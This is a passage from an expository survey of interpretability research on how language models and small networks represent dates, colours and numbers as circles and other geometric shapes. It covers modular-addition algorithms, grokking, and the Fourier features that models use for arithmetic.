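Most of these studies started from one expected shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) instead compared seven candidate shapes on the same activations in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. In their method, SMDS, the researcher specifies each shape by the distances between its points. If δ is the gap between two dates as a fraction of the year, the distance is δ on a line and 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) on a circle. So 1 January and 31 December are about as far apart as possible on the line but very close together on the circle.

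SMDS places the dates at points that have these ideal distances, then uses regression to find the linear projection that brings the activations closest to those points. The error on unseen examples, called stress, is

S = Σ (projected distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

with the sums running over all pairs of examples. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit.

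Each short prompt describes three people, with statements such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and ends with a question about who came first. The eight models tested are from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each kind of expression, the table gives the shape that scored best in the most models and the range of the models' best scores.

| Expression | Most common best shape | Models, out of 8 | Best scores |
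|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar dates | Circle | 7 | 2.1–3.3 |
| Durations, from a day to four years | Line with logarithmic spacing | 8 | 2.7–3.4 |
| Frequencies, such as "every day" | Line with logarithmic spacing | 8 | 3.4–3.9 |
| Events of the twentieth century | Semicircle | 6 | 1.1–2.6 |
| Clock times | Circle | 7 | 1.1–1.5 |

The circle for dates and the semicircle for historical events match the loop of 365 dates and the open curve of years. The logarithmic spacing is more doubtful because, as Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge, the durations and frequencies in the prompts were already spaced roughly logarithmically. Clock times fit every shape poorly.

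The scores of competing shapes were often close, and the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. In a control on durations, random labels scored only about 0.5, against 2.2 to 2.6 for the true ones, so SMDS does not simply produce whatever shape the researchers look for. But it finds the projection that best fits each candidate shape. Activations with thousands of dimensions can contain a good circle in some directions and a fair line in others, so a higher score for the circle doesn't rule out the line.

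The best-scoring shape also depends on the question. When the prompt ended by asking who was born in summer, the activations at its last token formed clusters by season, although the dates still lay on a circle earlier in the prompt. For cities around the world, a sphere scored 0.30 to 0.37 higher than a flat map in all three models tested, an improvement on Gurnee and Tegmark's latitude and longitude.

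Tiblias and colleagues also added random noise to the activations of dates in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Noise within the two dimensions that SMDS had selected lowered the model's accuracy, while the same noise in small random subspaces had no detectable effect. The model evidently uses the information in those two dimensions, but this does not show that it computes by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has circles for weekdays and months but does calendar sums by ordinary base-10 addition.

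### What a plot of seven averages can show

Many pictures of the weekday ring show seven points, each the average of many activations for one day. The calendar order of these points is solid evidence that the arrangement isn't random. Seven points can be ordered around a ring in 360 ways, ignoring direction and starting point, so a random arrangement would match the calendar one time in 360. For twelve months the chance is about one in 20 million.

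A computer can draw a smooth closed curve through any seven points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, stress that the parts of the curve between the days come from the fitting procedure. Only activations that fall there, or experiments that move an activation there, can show whether those positions represent anything in the model.

PCA also orders components by how much variance they explain, so the first ones may not represent the concept a researcher is studying. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days. The first component mostly tracked the clock time, and the weekday ring lay in the second and third. A plot of only the first two components would have flattened the ring onto one of its axes, leaving some days on top of each other. In the SAE clusters from GPT-2, the first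 component had similarly been intensity.

Averaging also hides the spread within each day. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. They used about a third of them to locate the plane of the ring, then projected the activations of the rest onto it. The activations for any one day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, while the averages of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the activations for different days overlapped heavily.

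Most of this spread came from the preceding words. When the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, the seven points usually shifted as a group from one excerpt to the next, keeping their arrangement and orientation. The sum formula for activations predicts this shared shift. After the researchers subtracted each excerpt's seven-day average from its points, the spread within a day fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared.

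## How do language models arrange colours?

Colours vary in hue (red, orange, yellow and so on), lightness, and saturation (how far a colour is from grey), whereas weekdays and months vary along a single cycle. Hue is also a cycle, since purple leads back to red, but lightness runs from black to white. Researchers can therefore use colours to test whether a model can combine a cycle with other kinds of variation. They can also compare the model's arrangement of colours with human judgements of how similar the colours look.

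### A map of human colour perception

The usual standard is CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination published in 1976. It gives each colour three coordinates, chosen so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a coordinate runs from green to red, and the b coordinate runs from blue to yellow. Greys lie on the line where a and b are both zero. The angle around this line gives the hue, and the distance from it gives the saturation.

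On a computer screen, pure red is at about (53, 80, 67), orange at (75, 24, 79) and pure blue at (32, 79, −108). Red is therefore about 61 units from orange and 176 from blue. Under controlled conditions, the smallest difference people can notice is about 2.3 units.

CIELAB is only an approximation. Bevil Conway and co-workers, who measured brain responses to colour, call the geometry of colour "unsettled despite centuries of study".

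A model's activations have thousands of coordinates and CIELAB has three, so researchers usually compare distances within each space. In CIELAB, red is closer to orange than to blue, and one can check whether the same holds for a model's activations for the three words. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes many such comparisons and summarises them with Kendall's τ:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / all comparisons

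A τ of 1 means that the two spaces always agree on which pair is closer, and 0 means that they agree half the time, as they would by chance.

### Colour names

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied this method to BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They used a study in which 51 people named 330 colour chips, and kept the 18 most common names. They placed each name in CIELAB at the average position of the chips people gave that name. For the models, they put the names into sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaged the activations.

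In their best layers, BERT and ELECTRA reached a τ of 0.24 and 0.23, which means they matched CIELAB on about 62% of comparisons. The match disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. However, fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also reached 0.23. Most of the match therefore seems to come from which words occur near each other, with the transformer adding little.

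They also trained linear probes to predict a chip's CIELAB coordinates from the activations for its names. Probes on BERT and ELECTRA explained 74 to 78 percentage points more of the variation than probes trained on shuffled coordinates. This result is weaker than it looks, because the probe could learn a separate colour for each name even if the model had arranged the names at random. Each chip's input was a weighted average of the activations for at most 18 names, and the probe had 1,024 weights for each coordinate. Simple counts of neighbouring words did almost as well, at 70 to 72 points.

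Warm colours such as red and yellow matched CIELAB better than cool ones such as blue and green. Colour names that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched it less well, presumably because these phrases give little information about how the colour looks.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the comparison to newer models and more languages. One of their datasets has about 8,500 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green". Another has about 21,000 more inventive names in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". They averaged each layer's activations over all tokens in a description, and compared them with CIELAB using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA converts every distance d into a closeness score:

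closeness = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the median distance, so identical colours score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. CKA computes this score for every pair of descriptions in both spaces, subtracts the averages and measures how well the two sets of scores match. The result is 1 if the patterns are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

The table gives their results for five text-only models. The CIELAB columns show averages over five samples of 122 English descriptions. The language columns use the same measure to compare how a model arranges the same colours in two languages, averaged over language pairs.

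| Model | Best match with CIELAB | Layer of best match | Match with CIELAB in last layer | Match between languages, layer 0 | Match between languages, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | about 4 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

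The match with CIELAB is weak and peaks at or near the embedding (layer 0). In three of the five models, it peaks at the embedding itself, before the model has done any computation.

Shared words may explain much of this early match. "Dark green" and "light green" have a token in common, so their averaged embeddings are similar, and the two colours are also fairly close in CIELAB. Descriptions with a basic colour word reached 0.31 to 0.41 at their best layer, while the rest reached 0.07 to 0.10. Loyola and colleagues conclude that basic colour words anchor the geometry, but repeated words could also explain the difference.

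They also conclude that the models learn how people talk about colour more than how colours look, because the languages match each other better than they match CIELAB. This may be right, but they treat CKA scores only as relative comparisons across layers.

Linear probes told warm colours from cool ones with up to 96.7% accuracy, in layer 6 of Mistral 7B. Loyola and colleagues argue that probes are more accurate when a model's representations match the CIELAB colour space more closely, but only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they computed were statistically significant. They did not intervene on any activations, so their results describe the geometry but do not show whether the models use it.

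*Transient Emergence of Perceptual Geometry in LLM Representations* (2026) compares each layer of the models it tests with human judgements of colour, pitch and emotion. It also finds that the human-like arrangement appears only in some layers. Llama 3 8B has the clearest arrangement of colours among the models tested.

A low CKA score doesn't rule out a neat circle of colours. CKA compares whole activations, which also encode the language, the grammar and much else. A circle in two of 4,096 dimensions would hardly affect the score.

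Modell and colleagues found a loop of colours when they looked at only the first three principal components of embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding model. They gave the model inputs of the form "The color of the object is red. What color is the object?", with colour names from a large online survey. The names followed the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. Distances along the loop matched differences in hue only roughly, and they call the match "weakly plausible".

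Before the analysis, Modell and colleagues removed names for colours with low saturation or high brightness, names that didn't obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers. This left mostly strong colours, which differ mainly in hue. The loop therefore shows that the embeddings order hues in a cycle, but not how they represent pink, grey or pale blue. The researchers also saw clear structure in further components that hue did not explain.

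### Hex codes

A hex code such as #FF0000 specifies a colour by the amounts of red, green and blue light it contains. Each pair of characters is a base-16 number with a maximum of FF, or 255, so #FF0000 is pure red. A model can learn that orange resembles red from the contexts in which the two words appear, but to work out which colours an unfamiliar hex code resembles, it has to use the digits.

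GPT-4 can judge colours from these codes. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked it to rate the similarity of pairs of colours from 0 to 1, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. A map drawn from GPT-4's ratings reproduced the colour wheel. The human ratings came from earlier published research, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training, and it was also trained on images. Its colour naming also varied with the language of the question. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue, and GPT-4 used both when it named the codes in Russian. These results concern the model's answers and don't show how it represents colours internally.

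*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* studies activations directly, using about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color". It records Llama 3.1 8B's activation on the last token at layer 19 of 32. In a PCA projection, the activations lie on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as its other dimension. Because the model is about to predict a colour name, the shape may partly reflect that name.

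They then tested whether the shape affects the model's answers:

1. They kept enough principal components to cover 90% of the variation.
2. They divided the activations into 5 to 10 groups by hue and found the centre of each group.
3. They marked 5 to 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair of neighbouring centres.
4. They shifted the activation of one prompt towards each point in turn and recorded the probabilities of "red", "orange", "yellow", "green", "blue", "indigo" and "purple" as the next word.

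The probabilities changed smoothly from one colour name to the next. This is causal evidence that the activations in these directions influence which colour the model names. The evidence covers only hue, because the researchers varied the hue and all seven words name hues. The test also does not isolate the bowl, because the components they kept may include more than the three they plotted.

### Images

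Vision-language models take images as well as text. An image encoder converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes like text tokens. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied how three of these models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B) represent the colours of simple shapes. For each of 100 hues, they averaged the activations from images of shapes in that hue, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1.

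The 100 arrows formed a closed but uneven ring, with the greens bunched together. The patterns of distances in the three models' rings were very similar, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. Savietto and colleagues suggest that language distorts the ring because people call all the bunched hues "green", but they leave open whether the language model causes the distortion.

Part of the bunching at the greens may arise because the researchers spaced their hues evenly on the HSV colour wheel and used that as their standard. The HSV wheel is a simple rearrangement of the red, green and blue amounts and was not built to match perception. Its strongest greens, between 90° and 150°, cover only about 20° of hue angle in CIELAB, a colour space designed to approximate perception. A ring that perfectly matched human perception would therefore also look bunched at the greens.

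Hue also takes up more than one plane in these models. On a flat circle, two hues become steadily less similar as they move apart, until they are on opposite sides. In the vision-language models, similarity fell for roughly the first 90° of separation and then rose. The loop from the weekday example, with the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), behaves this way. Two points on it are least similar, at −0.56, when they are about 104° apart, and their similarity rises to 0 when they are on opposite sides.

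Savietto and colleagues also tried to change the colour that the models report. If r and b are the arrows for red and blue, they replaced each image activation h with

h − (h·r)r + (h·r)b

This removes the part of the activation that lies along red and adds the same amount along blue. With this change, Qwen described a red rose as blue. In 300 such tests on 60 real photographs, using six colours, Qwen named the new colour in 84.7% of cases, InternVL in 88.4% and Gemma in 95.7%. When the directions came from linear probes instead, the rate was only 3.7% for both Qwen and Gemma. This is an example of a probe finding information along a direction that has little influence on the model.

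These high success rates show that the averaged directions strongly affect the models' answers. But each test switched one of six colours to another, which would work just as well with six separate one-dimensional features, so the results don't show that the models use the ring.

The ring does help predict how confident the models are. Savietto and colleagues asked the models which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target colour. The gap in similarity between the chosen square's arrow and the others correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the HSV wheel. This finding is only correlational, and they did not test whether CIELAB distance predicts confidence equally well.

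Pach, Bader and colleagues found in *The Latent Color Subspace* that the image generator FLUX.1 orders colours by hue, saturation and lightness in the compressed space where it stores images. They could predict and control the colours in a generated image by moving through that space. Unlike a language model, which usually only has to produce the right word, FLUX.1 has to reproduce the exact shade.

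### Are hue and lightness one feature or two?

The bowl in Llama 3.1 8B could be a single three-dimensional feature, or a circle for hue plus a separate line for lightness. Under the statistical test for irreducible features, the answer depends on whether lightness gives any information about the other two coordinates.

If the hex codes lay on a cylinder, with every hue equally common at every lightness, hue and lightness would be independent, so the shape would split into two features, a circle and a line. On a bowl, the height determines the distance from the centre. If the height is the square of that distance, the points at height 1 form a ring of radius 1, and those at height 0.25 form a ring of radius 0.5. This dependence between the coordinates suggests that the bowl is a single feature.

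This is weak evidence, for two reasons. The test is about colours as they occur across many texts, but the researchers chose the hex codes, and a different choice could weaken or strengthen the dependence. Hue and lightness are also related in the colours themselves. The strongest yellow on a screen has a lightness of 97 and the strongest blue only 32, so a model with separate features for hue and lightness would still show some dependence between them.

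None of these studies calculated the separability or mixture index for colours. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* used links between the activity of SAE entries to recover the colours as one group of entries, but it did not check whether that group splits into hue and lightness. Whether the models represent saturation is even less clear. Goodfire's *neural geometry* (2026), a summary by the company where much of the hex-code work was done, refers to an "HSL manifold", for hue, saturation and lightness, but the hex-code paper itself describes only hue and lightness.

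An intervention could settle more directly whether lightness is separate from hue. One could change only the lightness coordinate for "dark blue", see whether the model now describes a light blue, and repeat this with dark red and dark green. If the same shift worked for every hue, lightness would be a separate feature. Savietto and colleagues found this kind of separation between colour and shape. They compared arrows for 36 combinations, such as "red square" and "blue triangle", and found that similarity depended on whether two objects shared a colour or a shape, but hardly on which one they shared. A grid of hues and shades would allow the same comparison within colour.

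## How do small networks do modular arithmetic with circles?

Most studies of calendar and colour circles describe a shape without showing how a model computes with it. Small networks trained on a single task are easier to analyse, and of these tasks, researchers have studied modular addition most closely. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks work modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. Weekdays work modulo 7. If Monday is 0, then Saturday is 5, and four days later is 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2, or Wednesday.

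A circle suits modular arithmetic because numbers can be added as angles, and a full turn leads back to the start. If the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, each number n is n sevenths of a turn from 0. Turning by five sevenths and then by four sevenths makes nine sevenths, which ends at the same place as two sevenths, and 2 is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

### Working out 5 + 4 modulo 7

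A network stores coordinates and not angles. The number n has the coordinates cos(2πn/7) and sin(2πn/7), which puts 5 at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 5 and 4, the results are

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

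sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2, the right answer. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by taking the dot product of this point with the position of c. The score equals cos(2π(9 − c)/7), so it is 1 for the right answer and about 0.62 for its neighbours, 1 and 3.

A second circle widens this narrow lead. On it, each number is two sevenths of a turn from the one before, so the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The same calculation gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.22 each.

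| Candidate answer | Score on first circle | Score on second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Each circle alone gives two wrong answers a score of 0.62, so neither is better than the other. The high-scoring wrong answers are different for each circle, so only the right answer scores highly on both. Using both circles increases its lead over the closest wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Each circle is a Fourier feature, a pair of directions holding the cosine and sine of a number for a given period. Its frequency is the number of turns around the circle as n runs once through the modulus, which is 1 for one circle and 2 for the other.

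Larger moduli need this help more. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the runner-up scores 0.998.

### Networks that generalise late

Modular addition first attracted attention because small networks trained on it can memorise their training examples and fail on all others, then generalise perfectly after much more training. Power, Burda and colleagues reported this late generalisation in *Grokking* (2022) and named it "grokking". They found that smaller training sets require more training before it happens.

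In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) linked the change to the network's embeddings. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, representing each input as a list of 256 numbers. While the network was only memorising, PCA showed no structure in these lists. When it began to generalise, the lists formed a circle when plotted on the first two principal components.

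Liu and colleagues explained why structure helps with a simpler network, which adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes only the sum to an MLP. In ordinary addition, 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 both make 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the MLP receives identical input for both pairs, so a network that has learned 6 + 8 also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. They acknowledge that PCA could have missed some earlier structure, so the circle's timing suggests but doesn't prove that generalising depends on the circle.

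### Taking a network apart

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) provided stronger evidence in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and keeping the rest for testing. The network had an activation size of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

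The fully trained network computes the sum with the trigonometric identities above. Its embeddings hold cosines and sines at a few frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of these frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. To use the identities, the network must multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because the weight it gives to one number can depend on the other.

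Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's activations and outputs:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions clearly worse. Removing everything else reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%.
- Keeping only ten directions in the MLP's output, the cosine and sine for each frequency, halved the loss.
- Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would give 4.73.

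They then tracked how the circles developed during training by removing the five frequencies from the output at each stage and measuring the loss on the training pairs. Removing them has little effect on a network that has only memorised the pairs, but it raises the loss of one that relies on circles. This effect grew steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs remained poor. That performance jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised solution. The ability to generalise therefore formed gradually, even though test accuracy changed abruptly. The measurement requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so it could not have predicted when the jump would come.

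They attribute the loss of the memorised solution to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the network's weights. The circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours them. Barez and colleagues describe a similar explanation, in which memorising and generalising circuits compete and differ in efficiency. This explanation correctly predicted that networks could also lose the ability to generalise, or "ungrok".

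However, weight decay can't be the whole explanation. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained never generalised without weight decay or a similar penalty, but the two-layer networks in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) did. Such penalties only helped those networks generalise sooner or from fewer training examples.

### The pizza algorithm

Networks can also use the same circles in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, as in Nanda and colleagues' experiment. The other had attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight, so its attention layer could add the two embeddings but not multiply them before passing the result to the MLP.

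Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and reached 100% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues call the method with the trigonometric identities the clock algorithm, and the method they found in the network with fixed attention the pizza algorithm. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the pizza algorithm works as follows:

1. Place 5 and 4 on the circle, exactly as in the clock algorithm.
2. Average the two points. Their midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), which lies inside the circle at four and a half sevenths of a turn.
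3. Double the angle of the midpoint. This gives nine sevenths of a turn, the position of 2.
4. Score each candidate answer by a dot product with its position.

Doubling the angles is necessary because midpoints for the same answer can lie on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 all equal 2 modulo 7. The midpoints of the first two pairs are at one seventh of a turn, and those of the last two are at four and a half sevenths, half a turn away. All four therefore lie on one line through the centre. Doubling turns the half-turn difference into a full turn, so all four midpoints end up at the same angle. Each answer has its own line, and the region around that line forms two opposite slices, like those of a pizza.

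The network can also double an angle without multiplying the inputs. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. For the midpoint of 5 and 4, this gives a new first coordinate of 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives a second coordinate of 0.79. The point (−0.14, 0.79) lies at an angle of about 100 degrees, close to the position of 2 at 103 degrees.

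Trained networks use a more accurate version of this. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), each neuron responds most strongly to one angle of the midpoint and adds to the answer scores a cosine wave shifted by twice that angle. Adding up the outputs of hundreds of neurons approximates an integral, much as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve, and the integral gives twice the midpoint's angle. Yip and colleagues worked this out for one network and confirmed it on 150 more.

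### Telling the two algorithms apart

If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, one circle gives candidate c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.90 for 4 + 5 but 0.22 for 3 + 6, although both make 2 modulo 7. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The clock algorithm doesn't have this problem.

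Zhong and colleagues used this difference in one of their tests, which measures distance irrelevance. This is near 0 if the score of the right answer depends only on how far apart a and b are, and near 1 if the distance makes no difference. Another test measures how the output scores respond to small changes in the two embeddings. In the pizza algorithm only the sum of the embeddings matters, so changing either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one depends on the position of the other. They also measured each network's accuracy when only its three most important circles were kept.

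| Test | Ordinary attention (clock) | Fixed attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the effects of changing a and b | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

When only one circle was kept in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%. This reduced network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. The full network avoids these failures by using six circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle can be close together on another.

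They then trained many networks whose attention was a mixture of ordinary and fixed attention. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to use the clock method, and those with mostly fixed attention tended to use the pizza method, with a fairly sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to use the clock method.

### Two algorithms or one?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), treats these two algorithms as versions of one general method. It compares the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders for several small moduli can identify a number. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer down to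 a group of numbers that lie close together on that circle, and the right answer is the only number in all the groups.

This pattern appeared in transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks matched this prediction. However, the theory leaves out how a network combines its two inputs, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ.

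In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with ordinary and with fixed attention implement the same algorithm. They trained 703 networks of each kind on addition modulo 59 and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons. If attention had already added the angles, as the clock algorithm requires, these inputs would lie on a circle for each frequency. Instead, they formed a filled disc of midpoints between the two numbers' points on the circle, even in a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

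Their results are good evidence against a pure clock, but they don't show that the two kinds of network are identical. In the networks with ordinary attention, some neurons also received a term that depends on a + b, which the clock algorithm would provide. The statistical distance between the two kinds of network, which is 0 when two distributions are the same, was only 0.03 for where neurons responded most strongly, but 0.78 for how similar the effects of changing a and b were. A sliding scale between pizza and clock fits these results better than two separate algorithms or a single one.

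The output scores can also be misleading about which algorithm a network uses. Yip and colleagues found that some "pizza" networks have scores closer to the clock formula, because extra circles at twice the main frequencies compensate for the pairs that the pizza algorithm handles badly. The experiments by Nanda and colleagues don't distinguish the two algorithms either, because the ten directions they studied come after the MLP, and by then both algorithms have produced the cosine and sine of the summed angle.

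Even a network without attention can come close to a perfect answer by combining many frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11. Each neuron's contribution contains a factor like the one in the pizza algorithm, which shrinks as a and b move apart. They proved that in an idealised version of the network, the remaining errors raise the scores of just two wrong answers, 2a and 2b. For 4 + 5 modulo 7, their formula gives a score of 2.5 to the right answer, 2. It gives 0.75 to 1 and 3 (the remainders of 8 and 10), and −1 to the rest.

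Researchers still use the older names. For example, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which adapts the experiment by Nanda and colleagues to several artificial "languages", describes the original network as using the clock algorithm.

### When the circle is hidden or missing

Some circles appear only if the numbers are in the right order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, since 3¹ to 3⁶ leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Two numbers can therefore be multiplied by adding their exponents modulo 6. For 5 × 4, the exponents are 5 and 4, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The answer is 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 6, as does 20. A network could therefore multiply with a circle on which the numbers follow the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses a transformer trained on modular multiplication in this way. Earlier researchers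 had looked for frequencies with the numbers in their ordinary order, and reported that multiplication used all of the frequencies with no clear pattern.

Other networks have no circle. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had embeddings close to perfect circles, and only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

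Theory also suggests that training does not always produce circles. In the analysis by He and colleagues, each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency with the best starting strength and alignment grows fastest until it dominates. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a network with a single neuron can still have a mixture of frequencies at the end of training.

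A circle in a network's activations doesn't identify the algorithm, because the clock and pizza algorithms start from the same circle. To identify it, researchers have to examine how the network combines its inputs, preferably by changing them and measuring the effect on the answer. This matters for pretrained language models, where researchers have also looked for the clock algorithm. Feucht and colleagues found that a model can even have a circle and add without using it, as Llama 3.1 8B does for calendar sums.

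## How do language models represent and add ordinary numbers?

Language models represent numbers along a direction in which they increase, and also on several circles, much like the small networks trained on modular addition. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around the way hours and weekdays do, so a model could add whole numbers on a line alone. If each number's distance from zero matched its value, the model could just add the distances. But language models seem to rely on the circles more than on the line.

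### Rough size and last digit

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right, and then measured how each layer changed the scores of the possible answers. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all even numbers, or of all numbers ending in 8.

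Fourier analysis describes such patterns as a sum of waves, each of which repeats after a distance called its period. A wave with period 2 can peak at every even number, while a wave with period 520 rises and falls only once over all the answers that GPT-2 XL can write as one token. Zhou and colleagues removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods up to about 10) from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both, and measured the remaining accuracy.

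| Outputs changed | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6. The long waves therefore supply the rough size of the answer, and the short waves determine its last digit.

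GPT-2 XL had learned these periods from ordinary text, since its number embeddings already contained strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-2 Small on addition from scratch, and it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

### A line and four circles

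Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the circles in one formula. They tested it on GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, without any extra training on sums. If h(a) is the activation for the number a, then

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

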